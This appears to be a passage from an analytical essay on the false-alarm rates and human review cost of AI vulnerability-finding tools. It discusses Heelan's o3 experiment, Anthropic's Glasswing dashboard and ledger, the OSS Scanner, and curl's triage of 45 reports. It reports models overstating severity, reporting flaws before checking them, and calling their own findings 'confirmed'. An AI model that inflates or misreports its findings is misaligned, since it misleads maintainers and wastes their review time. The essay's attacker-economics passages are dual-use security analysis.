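At Elastic, an engineer usually spends 30 to 60 minutes on an incoming report, so 45 minutes is a reasonable assumption. At 10% precision, a reviewer has to check ten candidates on average to find one real flaw, which takes 7.5 hours. At 90% precision, finding one takes 50 minutes. Reviewing 1,000 candidates takes 750 hours in both cases, but it yields 100 real vulnerabilities at 10% precision and 900 at 90%.

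Checking the random sample of 100 candidates would take 75 hours, compared with 600 for all 800 unchecked ones. With fairly little work, a company can therefore estimate how good a large backlog is.

The formula assumes that rejecting a candidate takes as long as confirming one. OpenSSL's developers say that ruling out a flaw can take longer. If confirming takes a time *c* and rejecting takes *d*, the cost of one real flaw is

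*c* + *d* × (1 − *p*)/*p*.

If reviewers take 30 minutes to confirm a real flaw and an hour to reject a false report, they spend 9.5 hours per real flaw at 10% precision and 37 minutes at 90%. Slow rejections therefore add the most review time when precision is low.

Published costs often leave out the labour of checking findings. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) compares ways of using AI models to search code, including a product that Semgrep sells. Claude Opus 4.8 with a carefully written prompt reached 71% precision and cost $0.77 per real finding. But if each candidate takes 45 minutes to check, a reviewer would also spend 63 minutes per real finding. The Contrast Security estimate that Stenberg quotes implies wages of about $72 an hour. At that rate, checking costs $76 per real finding, roughly 100 times as much as the computing.

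### Heelan's 100 runs with o3

Sean Heelan, a security researcher, was one of the first to publish figures for the false alarms along with the success. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), he describes testing o3, an OpenAI model, on a vulnerability he had found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network.

He gave the model about 3,300 lines of code that included the flaw. He told it which kind of flaw to look for, explained what an attacker might be able to do, and urged it to report nothing rather than a false finding. He sent the same request 100 times.

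| Result | o3, 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Found the known flaw | 8 |
| Concluded that there was no flaw | 66 |
| Reported a flaw that did not exist | 28 |

The results add up to 102, which Heelan does not explain, so the percentages are approximate. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model, found the flaw in three of 100 runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 never found it.

The model succeeded in 8% of its runs, but 22% of its reports were correct (8 of 36), because a run that ends with "no flaw" gives a reviewer nothing to check. All eight correct reports described the same flaw, so a reviewer who spent 45 minutes on each of the 36 reports would work for 27 hours to find one vulnerability. If she read them in random order and stopped at the first correct one, she would need only about four reports, or three hours, on average, but in a real search she would not know that there was nothing else to find.

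Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw in only one of 100 runs. While reading the other reports, he found a similar vulnerability that was new to him, which became CVE-2025-37899. He put the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50 but did not publish a full breakdown. At 45 minutes per report, that ratio means about 38 hours of checking for each correct report.

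So many false alarms can also make a reviewer less careful. Some of o3's reports on the first flaw showed that the obvious repair, which Heelan had himself proposed, was insufficient. He admits that with so many false reports he might not have read each one carefully enough to notice. The labour formula leaves out this effect because it assumes that the reviewer recognises every real flaw in the reports.

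Heelan chose the target, selected the code, named the type of flaw and read the output, and he did not call the work autonomous. It is still fair to say that o3 found the flaw, and readers can judge from his figures how much sorting the discovery required.

His ratio does not show how accurate current systems are. o3 had no tools in this experiment, so it could not test its own ideas. Lbath and colleagues cite an October 2026 result in which 94.5% of a system's reports on a company's production code proved true. That system was built on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a freely downloadable model.

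### Labelling everything an agent reports

Measuring raw precision directly requires labelling every finding an agent outputs, including the dull and implausible ones. In *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) came close to this for two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had the agents search 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, including sections of the Linux kernel, for particular types of flaw, then labelled every warning as true or false.

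| Agent and code | Warnings | False | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, C and C++ | 22 | 2 | 9% |
| Codex, Java | 22 | 7 | 32% |
| Claude Code, C and C++ | 54 | 40 | 74% |
| Claude Code, Java | 77 | 63 | 82% |

Overall, 80% of Codex's warnings were real (35 of 44), compared with 21% of Claude Code's (28 of 131). At 45 minutes per warning, a reviewer would spend about 57 minutes for each real flaw with Codex and three and a half hours with Claude Code. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code tended to report suspicious code before fully checking whether the problem could occur.

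A weakness of these figures is that Codex labelled its own warnings as well as its competitor's. People checked a sample of 621 labels from all the tools in the study and found about 94% correct. The sample included up to five true and five false warnings for each tool on each project. Codex had so few warnings per project that the sample should have included most or all of its 44, which makes serious bias in its own favour unlikely. But no maintainer confirmed the findings, and some, such as memory leaks, might count as ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities in a project like curl.

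The counts are also small. If people had relabeled just four more of Codex's 22 warnings in C and C++ as false, the false share would have risen from 9% to 27%. Such corrections would still leave a large gap between the two agents, but they would invalidate the claim that Codex is wrong 9% of the time.

The method of labelling can matter as much as the agent. Li and colleagues also tested Codex on C and C++ code with known vulnerabilities, where 40% of its warnings counted as correct (66 of 163), compared with 91% in the live projects. The two tests used different code and different labelling rules. In the test with known vulnerabilities, any warning that did not match one of them counted as false, although the researchers acknowledge that some could be real flaws nobody had recorded.

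Other researchers avoid calculating precision from such tests. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover known vulnerabilities, calls findings that match none of them "unverified, not false positives". *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports only the share of known flaws that an agent finds, and says measuring precision would need a different set of labelled findings.

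In an earlier test, Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), the company's security researchers reviewed and labelled more than 400 findings from the two agents in 11 open-source web applications. Claude Code, then running on Claude Sonnet 4, found 46 real vulnerabilities, 14% of its findings.

In June 2026, Semgrep measured a precision of 71% for Claude Opus 4.8, about five times this 14%. The models have certainly improved, but Semgrep also used different code and a prompt that it had tuned to be as effective as possible, so the two figures don't show how much precision has increased. With that prompt, a reviewer would have had few false alarms to discard, but Opus 4.8 found only about 13% of the vulnerabilities known to be in the code.

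## Checked and unchecked findings: Anthropic's open-source programme

Anthropic publishes most of the counts that XBOW and Google left out. Since May 2026 it has kept a public dashboard showing how many candidate vulnerabilities its models have found in open-source software, how many have been reviewed by outside experts, and how many have been sent to maintainers. Readers can use these counts to calculate a range for the raw precision and check some of the company's percentages.

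The searches are part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could find flaws before attackers had similarly capable AI models. Anthropic gave about 50 partner organisations access to the model Claude Mythos Preview, which they used to search their own software. Anthropic itself used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in the first month. That figure is separate from those on the dashboard, which covers only open-source software and includes findings by other Claude models.

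### Two routes to a maintainer

On the *reviewed route*, Anthropic passes a candidate to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the flaw, decides whether it is real, rates its severity, checks for an existing fix and writes the report for the maintainer. In a few cases, Anthropic's own staff do the review instead. The model can therefore be credited with finding the candidate, but not with screening it or writing the report.

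On the *direct route*, Anthropic sends the finding without this independent check and warns on the dashboard that these reports may contain false positives. The maintainer is the first person to check the finding, unless someone at Anthropic has already looked at it.

In May, Anthropic said it sent unchecked findings directly to maintainers when they requested it. The November dashboard describes direct disclosure in general terms and says it "also happens when maintainers specifically request" unchecked findings, which implies that some maintainers received them without asking. But on 8 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything in bulk. It is worth asking a project whether it agreed to check Anthropic's raw findings before writing that it did.

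By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports (63%) had gone out directly, without the firms' review. Anthropic's disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, makes this route sound like an exception. It states that every report "generally reflects a finding that a human security researcher has reviewed and confirmed".

### Unread is not rejected

The May counts below come from an Anthropic flowchart, which The Decoder describes in *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*. The November counts come from the dashboard.

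| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Reported in total | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainer | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

"Acknowledged" means only that the maintainer has responded, perhaps to dispute the report. Anthropic doesn't publish how many reports maintainers have turned down, so nobody can calculate an acceptance rate from the dashboard.

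By November the firms had not reviewed 31,590 candidates, 83% of the total. The raw precision is therefore between 16% (6,009 of 37,966), if all of these are false, and 99% (37,599 of 37,966), if all are real. In May the same calculation gave a range from 7.5% to 99%. More than five months of reviews have raised the lower limit a little, but the range is still too wide to say whether most candidates are real.

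The firms rejected only 367 candidates, or 6% of those they reviewed. A further 3,225 went directly to maintainers. That leaves up to 28,365 candidates, or 75%, that no firm had reviewed and no maintainer had received. Their quality is unknown, and it would be wrong to say that Anthropic discarded them.

The Decoder makes this mistake when it writes in a caption that maintainers had patched only 97 of "23,019 vulnerabilities". The implied patch rate of 0.4% is misleading because nobody had established that the 23,019 findings were vulnerabilities, and maintainers cannot patch flaws they have not been told about. By May they had patched 6% of the flaws reported to them, and by November 12%.

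Another error appears in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026), which says that Anthropic pointed the model at 281 projects and collected 23,019 candidates, which would be 82 per project. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects, so the average was at most 23. The 281 figure is the number of projects that had received reports, as Anthropic wrote on the dashboard in May.

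The backlog is growing. Between the two dates the firms reviewed about 27 candidates a day, while the models added about 91. At 27 a day, the firms would need more than three years to review the 31,590, even if the models stopped searching. In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, made a similar estimate in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026). He calculated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to report all of May's candidates at the rate it had kept until then. He noted that review might rule out many of them, leaving fewer to report, although someone would still have to check them.

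Anthropic could estimate how much of the backlog is valid without clearing it. If the firms checked a random sample of 400 unreviewed candidates and found 90% of them valid, the share for the whole backlog would probably lie between 87% and 93%. Checking the sample would take them about two weeks at their average pace.

### What the 94.2% measures

The *true positive rate* of 94.2% is the share of reviewed candidates that the firms judged real. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, which are real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to address.

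Anthropic gives a sensible reason for this definition. It relies on the firms for the count, and no one knows whether a maintainer plans to fix a flaw until she has read the report. The company adds that the firms can be wrong in either direction, and it calls the number of patches a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact.

Because of the definition, 94.2% is still a poor estimate of the share of candidates that are new vulnerabilities a project wants to fix. Anthropic has not published how many of the 6,009 valid findings are duplicates or unlikely to be fixed. It has reported 1,862 findings on the reviewed route, which leaves 4,147 that the firms confirmed but Anthropic had not reported this way. Anthropic says many confirmed bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Others may never be sent because someone has already reported or fixed them.

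It is even harder to apply the 94.2% to the candidates nobody has reviewed. Echo, which works to secure the software other firms build on, compiled Anthropic's May figures and, according to Help Net Security, warned that the 1,900 candidates reviewed by then were unlikely to be a random sample, so the 90.8% might describe only the best ones.

Anthropic's own numbers support Echo. The company prioritises high- and critical-severity flaws. In May, Mythos gave those ratings to 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates, or 27%. Reviewers had assessed 1,900 candidates in total, including 1,752 rated high or critical, or about 92%. The percentage is approximate because Anthropic itself assessed a few of the 1,752. The firms had read only about 150 of the nearly 17,000 candidates that Mythos rated less serious, which is under 1%.

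Subtracting the valid high and critical findings from the total suggests that about 139 of the 148 less serious candidates the firms read were real. This gives no sign that less serious candidates are less likely to be real, but the group is tiny and the firms may have had a particular reason for choosing it.

In May, Anthropic also used the reviewed findings to estimate how many of the 6,202 findings were serious vulnerabilities. Reviewers had confirmed 1,094 of the 1,752 they checked, or 62.4%, as both real and of high or critical severity. Applying this percentage to all 6,202 gave "nearly 3,900" serious vulnerabilities, even if the model found no more. The estimate is reasonable if the reviewed findings resemble the rest. Without that assumption, the true number could be anywhere from 1,094 to 5,544.

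### Hashes as sealed envelopes

Alongside its totals, Anthropic publishes a *disclosure ledger*, a list of findings that it has reported or plans to report. The ledger is public and must not describe unrepaired flaws, so each entry starts with a *hash*, a string of characters calculated from a text by a standard formula. Anyone with the text can repeat the calculation, but nobody can work out the text from the hash, and changing a single letter of the text produces a different hash.

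Suppose Claude discovers the missing ownership check in the invoicing program. Anthropic writes a document that gives the flaw's location, severity ratings, description and steps to reproduce it, but publishes only the document's hash in the ledger. It publishes the document itself once the disclosure window has closed. A reader can then calculate the document's hash and compare it with the published one. If the two match, Anthropic has not changed the finding since it published the hash, for example by lowering a severity rating that turned out to be exaggerated.

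Publishing these hashes is a useful safeguard, and few companies offer anything like it. Anthropic also keeps the hashes of findings it withdraws, so outsiders can count the withdrawals. But a matching hash does not show that the flaw is real or that a model found it without help. The commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so the hash is independent proof only from the day outsiders could see it.

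The ledger also covers a small part of the output. In November it had 7,349 entries, equal to 19% of the 37,966 candidates, and no hashes for most of the others.

### 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals

Garrity has counted the ledger's entries several times. His latest count, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in November, is as follows.

| Status in the ledger | Entries | Share of 7,349 |
|---|---|---|
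| Reported, not marked as fixed | 4,866 | 66% |
| Fixed | 217 | 3% |
| Not yet reported | 193 | 3% |
| Duplicate | 1,654 | 23% |
| Withdrawn | 419 | 6% |

The article gets several figures wrong. It says the 4,866 are "almost 13%" of the 5,276 entries that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn, but they are 92% of those entries and almost 13% of all 37,966 candidates. It puts the 217 fixed findings at less than 0.5% of all candidates, when they are almost 0.6%. It also says that 1,668 of the entries added since September were marked as duplicates, which is more than the total of 1,654.

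The statement that the 5,276 entries "have been validated as real unique vulnerabilities" is a more serious error. The 5,276 are the entries left after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals. The ledger's reported and fixed entries total 5,083, close to the dashboard's 5,087 reported findings, of which 3,225 went out without the firms' review.

Garrity argues that the duplicates and withdrawals cast doubt on the 94.2% rate. He made the same objection to an earlier rate of 91.4% in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), pointing out that the ledger then contained more withdrawn and duplicate findings than fixed ones.

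The objection is weaker than it looks, because most of the duplicates probably never went to the firms. In the ledger, "duplicate" means that Anthropic's own models found the same bug more than once. In November, Anthropic said it had marked many reported findings as duplicates and stopped counting them, which lowered three of its totals. It listed the total for direct reports among the three, but not the total for reviewed findings. Adding the 1,654 duplicates to the remaining 3,225 direct reports gives 4,879, which fits the "nearly 5,000" Anthropic gave in October. A finding that never went to the firms cannot affect the 94.2%, and a duplicate that did would count as real under Anthropic's definition.

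If this reading is correct, about a third of the reports on the direct route (1,654 of 4,879) repeated another of Anthropic's own reports, and maintainers had to find the overlap themselves or wait for Anthropic to find it. The duplicates are therefore better evidence about the direct route than about the firms' verdicts. They also suggest that many of the 37,966 candidates are repeats, so that figure should not be read as a count of separate flaws.

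Anthropic marks an entry as withdrawn if it retracts the finding, learns that the issue was already known, or edits the details and publishes a new hash. Some of the 419 withdrawals may therefore be corrections of good findings.

Delay causes some of the overlap with other researchers, because the longer a correct candidate waits for a reviewer, the more likely somebody else is to report or fix it first. In September, Garrity found 18 published findings that the maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. His June analysis mentions an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE, another organisation searching for vulnerabilities, had reported with a fix well before Anthropic did.

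### 217 fixed or 629 patched?

Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patched findings, nearly three times the 217 that Garrity found marked as fixed in the ledger. Part of the gap probably comes from timing. The dashboard counts a finding once the maintainers release a fix, while the ledger reveals its details only when the disclosure window closes. Anthropic generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details, to give users time to update. If an entry changes to "fixed" only then, a flaw patched in October would be among the 629 but not the 217.

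The waiting period does not easily explain the whole gap, though. When Garrity compared the two in September, the dashboard showed 421 patched findings and the ledger 202 fixed ones. By 2 November the 45 days had passed for all 421, yet the ledger had gained only 15 fixed entries. Anthropic may have extended some of the windows, which its policy allows. It may also not have updated some entries, since Garrity found that it revised the ledger rarely and in bulk. Infosecurity Magazine asked Anthropic for comment but had received no reply when the article appeared.

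The ledger has improved in other ways. In June, Garrity complained that it omitted the only CVE number mentioned in Anthropic's launch announcement, which identifies a flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The November dashboard lists that number.

The better figure for the number of fixes is 629, as long as the writer attributes it to Anthropic. The figure of 217 counts ledger entries marked as fixed, and a writer who uses it should say so. Anthropic's count of 733 identifiers does not measure fixes, because it includes identifiers whether or not a patch exists, and identifiers do not correspond one to one with findings. For example, one FreeBSD finding has two CVE numbers, and a single advisory for the remote desktop program FreeRDP covers three findings.

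Even 629 is a small share of what Anthropic reported. In May the company gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90-day period that maintainers usually have, some projects fix flaws without an advisory, and many maintainers were overloaded, some of whom had asked Anthropic to slow down.

The first reason now explains little. The 90 days for the 1,596 findings reported by 22 May ended in August at the latest. Even if all 629 patches were for these findings, 967 of the reports (61%) would have had no known patch in November, minus any that Anthropic has since removed as duplicates. Maintainers may have been overloaded, or they may have considered some reports wrong or unimportant. Outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed without knowing how many reports were rejected.

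### Severity ratings

Many headlines about Glasswing concern "high" and "critical" flaws, so it matters who assigned the severity ratings. Mythos rates each finding first. A firm may then revise the rating, and the maintainer may revise it again.

Echo compared the ratings for the 27 findings that had received CVE numbers by late May. Mythos had rated eight of them critical, 15 high, four medium and none low. The maintainers and independent scorers, using the standard CVSS severity scale, rated one critical, 16 high, eight medium and two low. They agreed with only one of Mythos's eight critical ratings. Mythos had overstated the severity of 13 findings and understated one, a flaw in the data-processing tool jq.

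One of the overstated findings was a flaw in Temporal Server, which coordinates tasks across computers. Mythos rated it critical because an attacker could control other users' workflows. The maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10, or low, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential and could affect only workflows they knew about. Mythos also rated a flaw in the storage program MinIO critical, while an outside firm rated it high and the maintainers rated it medium. In both cases the rating depended on who would realistically hold certain credentials, which is difficult to judge from source code.

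Twenty-seven findings are too few to estimate an error rate precisely, but Garrity saw the same tendency in September. Among ledger entries rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude had rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

Anthropic's November comparison looks much better. Claude's severity ratings matched the firms' for 88% of the 1,868 findings the firms had reviewed. Agreement was lowest for critical ratings, at 170 of 302 (56%).

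The 88% probably overstates the model's performance, because the comparison includes only findings in the ledger. Among these, the firms agreed that 96% of the flaws Claude had rated high or critical deserved one of those two ratings (1,373 of 1,430). In May, reviewers had agreed for only 69% of the valid findings (1,094 of 1,587). The model may have become better at rating severity, but Anthropic also prioritises reporting flaws that remain serious after review, so many that the firms downgraded may never have entered the ledger.

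The firms and the maintainers also use different standards to rate severity. Anthropic explains that maintainers often have rules for their own project that Claude does not know, so one assessor may rate a flaw critical and another may rate it low. Claims about severity should therefore state who assessed it. "Mythos estimated that 6,202 candidates were of high or critical severity" is correct, but "Mythos found 6,202 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities" presents the model's estimate as an established fact.

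### Sending everything: the OSS Scanner

In October 2026 Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities and deliberately sends the results straight to maintainers without human screening. The company said it was still "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", with only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates reviewed. The service was modelled on Google's OSS-Fuzz, which has offered open-source projects automated security testing since 2016.

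Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* quotes Anthropic's statement that the service's output is "fully model-generated, without human review or triage" and may be incorrect or invalid.

Maintainers have to apply, and Anthropic decides on each application. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), the service is for established projects whose teams already keep up with verified serious reports and have time for more. Anthropic emails each project a bundle of reports, then runs further scans. The usual 90-day deadline does not apply, but it may begin if Anthropic later validates a finding and informs the maintainers. Maintainers can pause the reports or leave the programme.

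Nobody screens the findings before the maintainers receive them, but people can still influence the search. Maintainers may tell Anthropic which parts to test, which inputs an attacker could control and how the project rates severity. If they do, they supply part of the threat model in advance, so it would be wrong to describe the service as free of human input.

Before the launch, penetration testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from an early version of the scanner, spread over 48 projects. Of these, 85 (88%) met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated a known issue or another finding, and one was invalid, so 99% were real. This is a strong result for unscreened output, but it covers only the findings that the model rated most serious.

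Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation also praised Anthropic's reports. He said that they, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better, whereas the AI reports of about 18 months earlier were "appalling". He added that a report with a working exploit is particularly quick to verify. OpenSSL's experience contrasts with curl's.

### curl's 45 reports

At the end of October, curl maintainer Max Dymond applied to join the scanner programme. On 5 November the project received an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. Claude had rated one medium and 44 low, and had listed 23 ordinary bugs separately. The outside firms had not checked the 45 vulnerabilities, because the scanner sends its findings without human review. The vulnerabilities are also missing from the November dashboard, which Anthropic had last updated three days before the email.

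Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' initial verdict on all 45 reports: five low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 plain bugs and four findings that were not bugs. This replaces an interim count published by Infosecurity Magazine, in which curl had assessed 34 reports, dismissed 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. The magazine also wrote that Stenberg had analysed the reports using the scanner, but the scanner produced the reports and curl's maintainers assessed them.

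By curl's standard, only 11% of the 45 reports were vulnerabilities, but 91% (41) identified a real problem. Anthropic's true positive rate can include real bugs outside a project's threat model, so a firm using that definition might have scored the same batch at up to 91%. Anthropic's dashboard could therefore show a rate above 90% even when a maintainer has the impression that most of the reported vulnerabilities are not vulnerabilities.

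The 11% rate is not a fair measure of Anthropic's findings in general. Many people had already searched curl with AI tools, and the model itself rated nearly all of these flaws as minor. The project had also just raised its threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 plain bugs might have counted a year earlier. Stenberg takes this into account and concludes that the reports were of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Plain bugs made up 80% of the batch, compared with about 43% of curl's other reports earlier in the year.

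The batch also shows that maintainers have to do the screening when the submitter does none. Since 26 October, curl has required people to file suspected flaws of low or medium severity as public issues, a rule announced in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026). Stenberg turned the 45 reports into separate issues with some scripts and "lots of manual fiddling", and spread them over several days to spare his team. The maintainers then assessed each one. Many reports came with a proposed patch, and a few of these were almost exactly right, but more often somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. When Stenberg published his post, 11 of the bugs were still open.

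He welcomed the bug reports because they help improve curl, but noted that the problems were mostly theoretical and that no user had run into them. He wrote that the project might reconsider taking part if future batches were equally trivial.

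## What the rejection rate shows about capability, cost and autonomy

curl's maintainers turned down 40 of the 45 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's scanner had reported, a *rejection rate* of 89%. The term covers any share of checked findings that somebody turned down. If the submitter's reviewers did the checking, it is the discarded share. If the recipient did, it is 100% minus the acceptance rate.

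A high rejection rate does not by itself prove that an AI system cannot find bugs or that people are better at it, and a low rate does not prove that the system needs no reviewers. Nor does the rate prove that attackers would have the same success rate with the same system. Each of these conclusions needs further premises, which are often false.

### Do many rejections mean that the system cannot find bugs?

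A capable system can still output mostly false vulnerabilities. If 50 of its 1,000 candidates are real, it has found 50 vulnerabilities, even though reviewers will reject the other 95%. A reviewer who can run a ready-made test on each candidate in a minute will confirm all 50 in about 17 hours. If each check takes 45 minutes, the reviewer will need 750 hours. The system is equally good at finding flaws in both cases, but far less useful in the second.

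The scanner that sent curl those 45 mostly trivial reports also found one of the project's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. According to Stenberg, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported it on 15 September 2026, and curl's security team confirmed it within hours. The team rated its severity high, as it had for only two other published vulnerabilities since 2021, and brought the next release forward by two weeks. The batch's 89% rejection rate is therefore a poor guide to the most serious flaw a system can find. Heelan's experiment with o3 also led to the discovery of a new Linux vulnerability, despite about 50 bad reports for each good one.

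A high enough rejection rate must count against a system, because a program that flags every line of code never misses a flaw, yet nobody would say that it finds bugs. How high depends on how rare real flaws are. Suppose that 100,000 functions contain 60 vulnerabilities. A reviewer who picks functions at random has to read about 1,667 of them for each vulnerability. If one in 20 of the system's candidates is real, reviewing those candidates is about 80 times as productive as picking at random. In code where one function in 20 is faulty, a system with that success rate would be no better than picking at random.

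Bug-finding tools that don't use AI can have high rejection rates too. Li and colleagues found that traditional tools often produced many more warnings than AI-based ones, and that most of the traditional tools' warnings were false.

When most candidates are bad, a system is less useful without a reviewer. Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how 11 experts at the company, which sells security software, spent a month and more than 500 hours testing Mythos. Only a fraction of the findings, which Tenable does not publish, were true exposures, meaning flaws that an attacker could reach and exploit and that no other protection already blocked.

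It does publish part of the computing bill. One analyst used more than 10 billion tokens, the units of text a model reads and writes, which cost $41,700. At that price, the whole team's 40 billion tokens would have cost roughly $167,000. The team's 500 hours, which included work other than checking findings, would have cost $36,000 at the $72 an hour implied by Contrast Security's estimate. In Contrast Security's example, however, the review cost about 400 times as much as the scan. The rejection rate alone therefore does not show whether people or computers account for most of the cost.

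Many rejections can also delay a system's good reports. According to an opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine written from the platform's point of view, HackerOne began in 2026 to prioritize reporters with a record of valid, reproducible, non-duplicate reports, so reports from everyone else wait longer.

### Do few rejections mean that nobody had to review the findings?

That would follow only if the reviewers saw a fair selection of the output and did nothing except reject.

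The findings chosen for review are often not a fair sample. Reviewers who start with the most convincing candidates will reject few of them, which may partly explain why outside firms judged 94.2% of Anthropic's reviewed findings real. An automatic check that passes only flaws a program can easily test will also leave reviewers little to reject, but it will keep them from seeing flaws like the missing ownership check in the invoicing program.

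Reviewers also lower severity ratings. In Anthropic's May count of findings that Mythos had rated high or critical, they rejected 165 as not real and judged another 493 to be real but less serious than Mythos had rated them. The rejection rate therefore leaves out three quarters of the findings on which they corrected the model.

A low rate can be the result of human work. Vincent Liu, who heads the security firm Bishop Fox, writes that the technology company Cisco reached a false-positive rate below 3% by building its experts' knowledge into the software around the model and having people validate every finding. On this account, the reviewers helped produce the low rate, so it isn't evidence that they are unnecessary.

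Sometimes a third party rejects bad reports before the recipient sees them. HackerOne's *Double your signal, double your fun* gives early results from a service in which the platform's staff helped filter incoming reports. The share of reports reaching customers that were valid rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. A recipient who uses such a service will reject few reports, however bad the original submissions were.

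A low rejection rate can also result from careless review. A company can test for this by mixing in candidates it knows to be false and counting how many the reviewers reject.

It also matters who confirmed a finding. SecurityWeek notes that a third party produced the May Mythos report on curl for Stenberg. The report listed five vulnerabilities as "confirmed", but curl's team accepted only one. Stenberg found the word a little amusing because the AI had confirmed the findings by itself.

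A low rejection rate would be good evidence if reviewers had checked a random sample without changing anything, and if recipients later agreed with them. Anthropic's test of its scanner before launch came fairly close. Only one of 97 findings was invalid, but the test covered only findings that the model had rated high or critical. Even with a low rejection rate, the number of reports matters, because a system that is wrong 1% of the time and sends 10,000 reports leaves volunteers with 100 false ones.

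### Does the rate carry over to attackers?

A high rejection rate from maintainers is reassuring about criminal use of a system only if the rejected findings are also useless to attackers.

An attacker can test a flaw by trying it. If it works, nobody has to agree on its severity or write an accurate report. An attacker can also use a flaw that someone else has reported but nobody has fixed, or one outside a bounty programme's scope. XBOW's 208 duplicates and 209 informative reports earned it little on HackerOne, but some of them might have been useful to a criminal.

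A model can also test candidate flaws itself. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* describes how Mythos writes code that should trigger a suspected flaw, runs it, and revises its theory if the test fails. If each test costs a dollar and one candidate in 20 works, finding a working flaw costs an average of $20 in tests, so an attacker can afford a 95% failure rate.

How much a failed attempt matters to an attacker depends on the target. Attackers can experiment on their own copy of an open-source program without anyone noticing, but every failed attempt against a company's website takes time and may crash something or alert the staff. Tenable adds that outsiders usually lack the source code of a company's own software, which makes the model much less powerful.

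Maintainers also accept flaws that are difficult to exploit. Stenberg expects an attack on curl's high-severity vulnerability would most likely just crash the program, because anything worse requires several conditions to coincide. A maintainer's acceptance rate can therefore overstate an attacker's success as well as understate it.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) tested how well AI agents detect and exploit vulnerabilities in smart contracts, programs that carry out transactions on a blockchain. The best agent detected 65% of the vulnerabilities from 22 real security incidents, but the study reports a real-world exploit rate of 0%. The gap may have narrowed since March 2026, when the study was done. Anthropic's Mythos turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks, while the company's previous leading model had produced two.

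In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security in April 2026, Bruce Schneier and David Lie cite those Firefox figures but call such examples a "highlight reel". Anthropic had not disclosed how often Mythos flagged sound code as vulnerable. They note that independent researchers have found similar models that detect nearly every real bug but also report plausible but nonexistent ones in patched code. A model that is almost always right would change computer security, but one that raises thousands of false alarms and still needs skilled people could produce the same list of successes. They conclude that without the false-alarm rate of the unfiltered output, nobody can tell whether the examples are representative.

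A defender of Anthropic could reply that one success is enough to prove an ability. Mythos found a 27-year-old bug in the operating system OpenBSD, and that bug is real no matter how many false alarms came with it. Schneier and Lie can accept this, because their argument is about how often the model succeeds and how much skill its user needs. Both matter in judging whether an amateur could use the model to break into a system.

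Anthropic has since answered part of their criticism by publishing its review counts, but as of November nobody had independently checked 83% of its candidates. A complete false-alarm rate would be more useful to defenders than for predicting attacks, since attackers can test which candidates work. It also would not apply to all software. Schneier and Lie expect Mythos to do best on code that resembles its training data, such as popular open-source projects, and worse on medical devices or industrial control systems, unless the attacker supplies the missing expertise.

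Attackers also don't have to wait for a reviewer to confirm that a flaw is real. Stenberg (2026) points out in *High-Quality Chaos* that attackers can use the same tools to find the same flaws before projects have time to fix them.

### How often are people wrong?

A rejection rate for AI reports shows that AI is worse than people only if people doing similar work have a lower rate. Bug bounty programmes published figures before AI became common. *curl bug-bounty stats* (Stenberg, 2024) gives the outcomes of reports to curl from April 2019 to October 2024, and HackerOne's *Improving Signal Over 10,000 Bugs* gives the outcomes for its whole platform in 2015.

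*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares how ten professionals and several AI agents performed when looking for vulnerabilities in the same university network of about 8,000 computers.

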